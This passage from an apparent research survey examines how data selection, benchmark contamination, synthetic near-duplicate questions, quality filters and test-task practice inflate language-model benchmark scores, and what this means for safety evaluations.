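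The gains did not extend to other tests. The table shows models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| How the researchers chose the data | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Suppose a developer used the ten common benchmarks as the metric and the other 39 as the outcome. Switching from DCLM-Baseline to data that targets the ten would raise the metric by 1.7 points and lower the outcome by 2.1, so the retained effect would be about −1.2. Mizrahi and colleagues describe this as Goodhart's law. A developer who compared the three filters only on the ten benchmarks would have picked the one that did worst on the other 39.

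The comparison is a little unfair to the data that targeted the ten, because both alternatives probably had some advantage on the 39. The data that targeted the 39 was selected using all of their questions, including the ones in the test. DCLM-Baseline's filter was chosen by trying candidates on benchmarks, and the 39 come from the same project's evaluation suite. The table compares only three kinds of filtered data, so the data that targeted the ten may still have been better than unfiltered text on the 39.

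Narrower targets had larger side effects. In a smaller set of experiments, selecting data to target MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, produced an MMLU score of 53.0. Targeting LAMBADA instead produced an MMLU score of 26.2, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Targeting all ten benchmarks together produced 48.9 on MMLU and the best average across the ten. On tests outside the target set, increasing the number of targeted benchmarks from one to five made little difference, but results improved steadily as the number grew to 39. Selecting data on one safety metric is similar to targeting a single benchmark. Using several different metrics would probably be safer, but a handful may not be enough.

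The choice of reference text may explain why quality filters help in some studies and not in others. In these experiments, selecting documents similar to Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9 on the ten benchmarks, almost the same as no filtering (56.0). Selecting documents similar to the questions and explanations used as reference text for DCLM-Baseline gave 60.2. The similarity filters that failed for Engstrom and colleagues selected for resemblance to Wikipedia, books and similar web pages. The choice of reference text also seems to matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Larger classifiers identified the intended documents more accurately than the simple one (82% against 75%), but models trained on the documents they selected did no better.

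The researchers also found that larger models do best with looser filters. They estimate that the best share of text to keep is 3% for a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and 30% for one of $10^{23}$, though the second figure lies beyond the range of their experiments. Mohri and colleagues found a trend in the same direction. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for it with ordinary quality classifiers and found none distinguishable from noise. The best filter strength for one model size may therefore not be the best for another, though nobody yet knows how fast it changes with size.

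### How often small experiments choose the better data

Developers can't train a full-size model on every candidate dataset, so they compare small models and hope the ranking holds at full size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often it does. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 14 sizes (4 million to 1 billion parameters), 25 datasets and three random seeds. The datasets included several common web collections with different filters and mixtures. For every size except the largest, they stopped the repeat runs early.

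In pairwise comparisons of 25 datasets, the dataset whose 150-million-parameter model had the higher average score on ten benchmarks also gave the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This method was wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs, but many of these probably involve datasets of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice makes little difference. Fitting a curve to results from several model sizes takes more computation and gave no better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size.

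The 80% is an average over very different benchmarks. Tiny models were enough to rank datasets for ARC-Easy. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions often beat chance only when they used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models. A benchmark was easier to predict if the datasets produced widely different scores, or if repeated training runs gave nearly the same score. Anyone choosing safety data with small models could check both properties before relying on a metric. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs could reach two percentage points on most tasks, which is as large as some of the differences between single runs in the alignment-document experiments.

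The choice of metric also mattered. Small models answer too few hard questions correctly for accuracy to show which dataset is better, so Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer, even when it would not have chosen that answer. With this measure, they could use models that took 0.01% of the final computation to pick the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks. These included two programming tests on which accuracy had been almost useless, but the measure did not improve predictions in the same way on two math tests.

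That advantage disappeared as the small models approached the size of the final one. Plain accuracy became the better predictor, and the probability measure sometimes predicted less well than it had at smaller sizes. The measure includes only the probability of the right answer, but a model trained on a lot of text about a subject may assign high probability to the wrong answers too. A base-model safety metric that recorded only the probability of a refusal could have the same weakness, since a refusal could become more probable than before while a harmful answer was even more probable.

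## Benchmark reuse and contamination in released models

Developers who choose training data with a public benchmark in mind can raise its score in ways they didn't plan, because the web contains many of the benchmark's questions and a lot of similar text. The presence of test material in training data, called contamination, has raised scores by ten points or more in controlled experiments, sometimes with little sign of improvement on other tests. But heavy reuse doesn't always ruin a test. Image classifiers kept almost the same ranking after nearly a decade of competition on the same test images.

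The effect on benchmark scores depends on what the training data contain. An exact copy repeats a test question word for word, often with its answer, which a model can recite to score well. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in other words. A model trained on it may learn to solve that problem, but its score overstates how well it handles problems it hasn't practiced. In task practice, the model trains on questions that aren't on the test but are of the same type, such as multiple-choice questions. This gives it an advantage over a model that knows just as much but isn't used to the format.

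### Exact copies, before and after post-training

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the score, about 100 raised it sharply, and the most copies raised it to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, every model's score fell to practically zero, the same as for models trained without copies of the test. The models had at most 344 million parameters, too few to do competition math, so the experiment had little chance of finding a general improvement in mathematical ability. It does show that rewording a test can reveal when a model's score depends on memorized answers.

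Further training can hide the effect of exact copies of test items. According to *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, a model can forget even a test item it has seen 144 times if it trains on more than five times the amount of text usually considered efficient for its size, as many current models do.

Post-training can bring back the effect of contamination after it has faded during pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In one version of the data, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two tests, GSM8K (math word problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks). By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. They then trained all the models on the official practice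 questions for each test, which contained no leaked items. In nearly every case, the contaminated models moved more than two points ahead, and the largest gap was four points.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so remembering the originals might help there. HumanEval is a separate set of Python tasks, so the lead on it is better evidence that the models learned something useful.

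Each of these gaps is small compared with its uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two models each get about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly ±3.8 points. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The agreement across models and tests is more convincing than any single gap.

The leaked items hardly changed the base model's score but did change the finished model's, the opposite of the pattern in most of the filtering experiments. A developer who checked only the base models would therefore have found nothing wrong. Post-training doesn't always have this effect, however. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but worsened them in models that had seen more. They suggest that fine-tuning made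 the more contaminated models forget what they had memorized.

### Reworded questions in Olmo 3's training data

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching for matching strings of text, which misses most rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead searched Olmo 3's published training data for semantic duplicates. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

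The researchers converted 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 GB of text, into vectors that represent meaning. They did the same for the questions in MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. For each question, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. A second model checked the matches that the first one accepted. On 190 pairs that the researchers labeled themselves, the first model accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of some kinds of real duplicate.

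The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers also ran the filters that several developers describe and some standard alternatives, which together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

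The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. In the example the paper gives, the test requires a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain such a function. This kind of code is so common that a model could hardly learn Python without reading some. By this definition, almost any large collection of code will contaminate an easy programming test.

To see how duplicates affect scores, the researchers split three tests in half: MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, ZebraLogic and MBPP. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. The related tests are TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. An earlier version of the study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), gives the scores.

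| Test | Extra training | Questions in the training half | Questions in the other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Least similar duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
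| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

(The scores without extra training are for the whole test.)

Performance on MuSR improved as much on the questions the researchers had held back as on the ones they had duplicated. Training on text that merely resembled MuSR questions had almost no effect. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the improvement extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

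The evidence that the improvement doesn't carry over to related tests is weaker, because two of those tests are poor comparisons. Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on TrueDetective, which may be too hard to show an improvement, and ARC-Challenge tests science rather than logic puzzles. In the closest pair, MBPP and HumanEval, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, so the model seems to have become better at programming.

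The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given MBPP question, so they fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, these models scored 13 to 17 points higher on the duplicated questions and 10 to 11 points higher on the others. This rate is realistic for MBPP, an easy programming test, but the search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore shows how much duplication at this rate could raise scores, but doesn't show that Olmo 3's published MuSR score is too high.

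Rewordings may also matter more as models improve. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, report that semantic duplicates act more like exact duplicates in more capable models. Some developers have started to check for semantic duplicates. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for shared meaning as well as shared text.

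### Synthetic questions close to a benchmark

Developers can now have a model write any number of practice questions in the style of a benchmark. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas et al., 2026) uses "benchmaxxing" to mean training on such data when they are close to the benchmark but don't contain its questions. In the paper's controlled experiments, this could inflate a benchmark score as much as training directly on the test.

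They measure this by comparing the benchmark with held-out questions that require the same ability. Let $B$ be accuracy on the benchmark and $H$ accuracy on the held-out questions, with subscript 0 for a model trained without the added data and 1 for a model trained with them. Their Inflation Score is then

$$\text{inflation} = (B_1 - H_1) - (B_0 - H_0)$$

Suppose that adding synthetic data raises the benchmark score from 50 to 70 and the held-out score from 48 to 53. The gap between them grows from 2 points to 17, so the inflation, which is the part of the benchmark gain that didn't carry over to the held-out score, is 15 points. If the benchmark is the metric and the held-out score is the outcome, the retained effect $R$ is 5/20, or 0.25, and the inflation is $(1-R)$ times the benchmark gain.

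The researchers also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting of the problem. Models trained on the synthetic data did much worse on the rewritten problems. This is stronger evidence of narrow learning than an unchanged score on a loosely related test, because a model that had learned the steps should still solve the rewritten problems.

An audit of 46 open-weight models found similar patterns, so the problem probably isn't limited to experiments. It is also hard to detect from the data. Comparing how examples would change the model during training detected it better than comparing their meaning, but still imperfectly. The documents that Tice and colleagues wrote from alignment questions are a safety version of such data, and they would pass most filters for leaked questions.

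### How quality filters can favor leaked questions

A developer who never looks at a benchmark can still increase the share of its questions in the training data. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web documents. Of these questions, 15 came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K and 10 from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

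The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline ranked all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions in the data in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would raise the questions' share of the data twentyfold, from 0.025% to 0.5%. A stricter filter that still kept all 25 would raise it further.

This classifier probably favors test questions because it learned what good text looks like from AI instruction data and a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A test question followed by a worked answer looks much like that text. The Gaperon team's own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, didn't noticeably favor test questions.

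Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 1% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 1 and 24% in that of OLMo 2, which used the DCLM classifier. Some of these matches are just stock phrases, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two datasets differ in other ways besides the classifier. The effect on scores is an inference, because they didn't train models with and without the benchmark questions.

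OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. The gap was also 6.2 points for one of the Gaperon models and 5.4 points for Mistral-7B. Either the same questions had leaked into all three models' training data or they were easier to begin with. A higher score on leaked questions therefore doesn't by itself show how much the leak helped.

The team also deliberately contaminated some models by mixing test questions into the data for the last stage of training. These models caught up with competitors on benchmarks and also improved on benchmarks that the team had left out of the mix. Memorizing answers can't easily explain that improvement, but practice with test questions in general might.

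### Practice on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of practice affects comparisons between released models. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention adding instructions or question-and-answer text to pretraining, or choosing the data mixture by its benchmark results. The researchers therefore compared models from before and after November 2023 by fitting

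$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, and $r$ is the accuracy from guessing. Once $\log C$ passes $c_e$, accuracy rises above guessing at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at the same computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

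The researchers then trained every model on the same questions, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and pretraining compute predicted scores more closely than it had before this extra training.

They also created the difference deliberately, using only older models. Models given practice outscored the same models without it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received further practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. If the first score is the metric and the score after equal practice is the outcome, the retained effect on GSM8K is $0.6/22.3$, or about 0.03.

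On MMLU, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't clearly have more knowledge. Their lead nearly disappeared when the test dropped the lettered options and counted the answer each model gave the highest probability. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use that method, and the newer models had no clear lead on them at first. Putting the same questions in multiple-choice format produced a lead of 11 to 12 points, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

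Equal practice also changed which models looked best. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, while the older Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, scored about as well as guessing at every size. Afterward, all three families followed nearly the same trend. The apparent gain in accuracy since November 2023, for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

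Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that base-model scores may not reliably predict scores after further training, and that comparing base models by their raw scores makes little sense. They compare training on the test task to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't consider it cheating. They recommend giving every model the same task-relevant training before evaluation.

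### When heavy reuse did little harm

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether years of competition had made two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, less reliable in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of old and new models on them.

Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the original test images and $L_{S'}$ its error on the new ones. Let $L_{\mathcal D}$ and $L_{\mathcal D'}$ be the errors it would have on unlimited images of each kind. The difference has three parts:

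$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal D}) + (L_{\mathcal D} - L_{\mathcal D'}) + (L_{\mathcal D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracketed term comes from fitting models to the particular test images, the second from differences between the two kinds of image, and the third from chance in drawing the new images.

Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the original test, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images. Later models tended to lose less, whereas fitting to the test should have made them lose the most, because their designers had more years of results on the same images to learn from. AlexNet, which started the boom in neural networks for images, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each additional point on the original test went with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7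 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder. Choosing only the easiest ones almost restored the original scores.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from more than a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Entrants could check their scores on a public test set throughout a competition, but the final ranking depended on a separate set that they could use only once. The researchers compared scores on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

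These studies concern selecting models, which optimizes less strongly against the test than selecting training data does. Image researchers trained on separate images and used the test mainly to decide which designs and settings to keep. If a thousand models are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the best score is just the luckiest. On a test with $n$ questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the best of a thousand scores is on average about 3.2 standard errors too high. That is 1.6 points on a test with 10,000 questions, but would be about 9 points on a safety test with 300, so small tests become unreliable sooner even when developers only choose among models. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation.

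Selecting training data changes what the model learns, and it can bring the test's content or format into the training data. A larger test can't fix this. Doubling the number of MuSR questions would have reduced the role of luck, but the score would still have been inflated, since scores rose even on the held-back questions.

### Differences between safety tests and ability tests

Leaked test items could raise or lower a safety score. A math question on the web usually comes with the right answer, but a harmful request may come with instructions for carrying it out. A model that memorized the toxic web sentences used in RealToxicityPrompts might complete them as written and get a worse score. A toxicity filter would tend to remove those sentences, while a quality filter that rates AI-style answers highly might favor harmful requests followed by refusals. Hiding safety questions among ordinary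 web pages, as Godey and colleagues did with exam questions, would show how a particular filter treats them.

The problem of format applies more directly here. Tice and colleagues could describe the situations in their two-choice test without lettered options and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each action. If most of the improvement disappeared, the documents would mainly have taught the model to answer questions in the lettered format.

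Giving every model the same practice before testing is harder with safety benchmarks. Practice with multiple-choice questions helps a model show what it knows without teaching it many of the tested facts. But practice in refusing harmful requests teaches the behavior the test is meant to measure, so it could hide real differences between base models. Practice on harmless questions in the same format would avoid this problem.

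Narrow learning may also matter more for safety than for usefulness. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a model that generalizes poorly may still be useful if developers can include all common tasks in the training data. Someone who mostly needs ordinary Python functions may not care whether the model could solve an unfamiliar problem. But a safety test usually stands in for situations that developers can't list in advance, and a model that behaves well only in situations similar to the test could fail in others.
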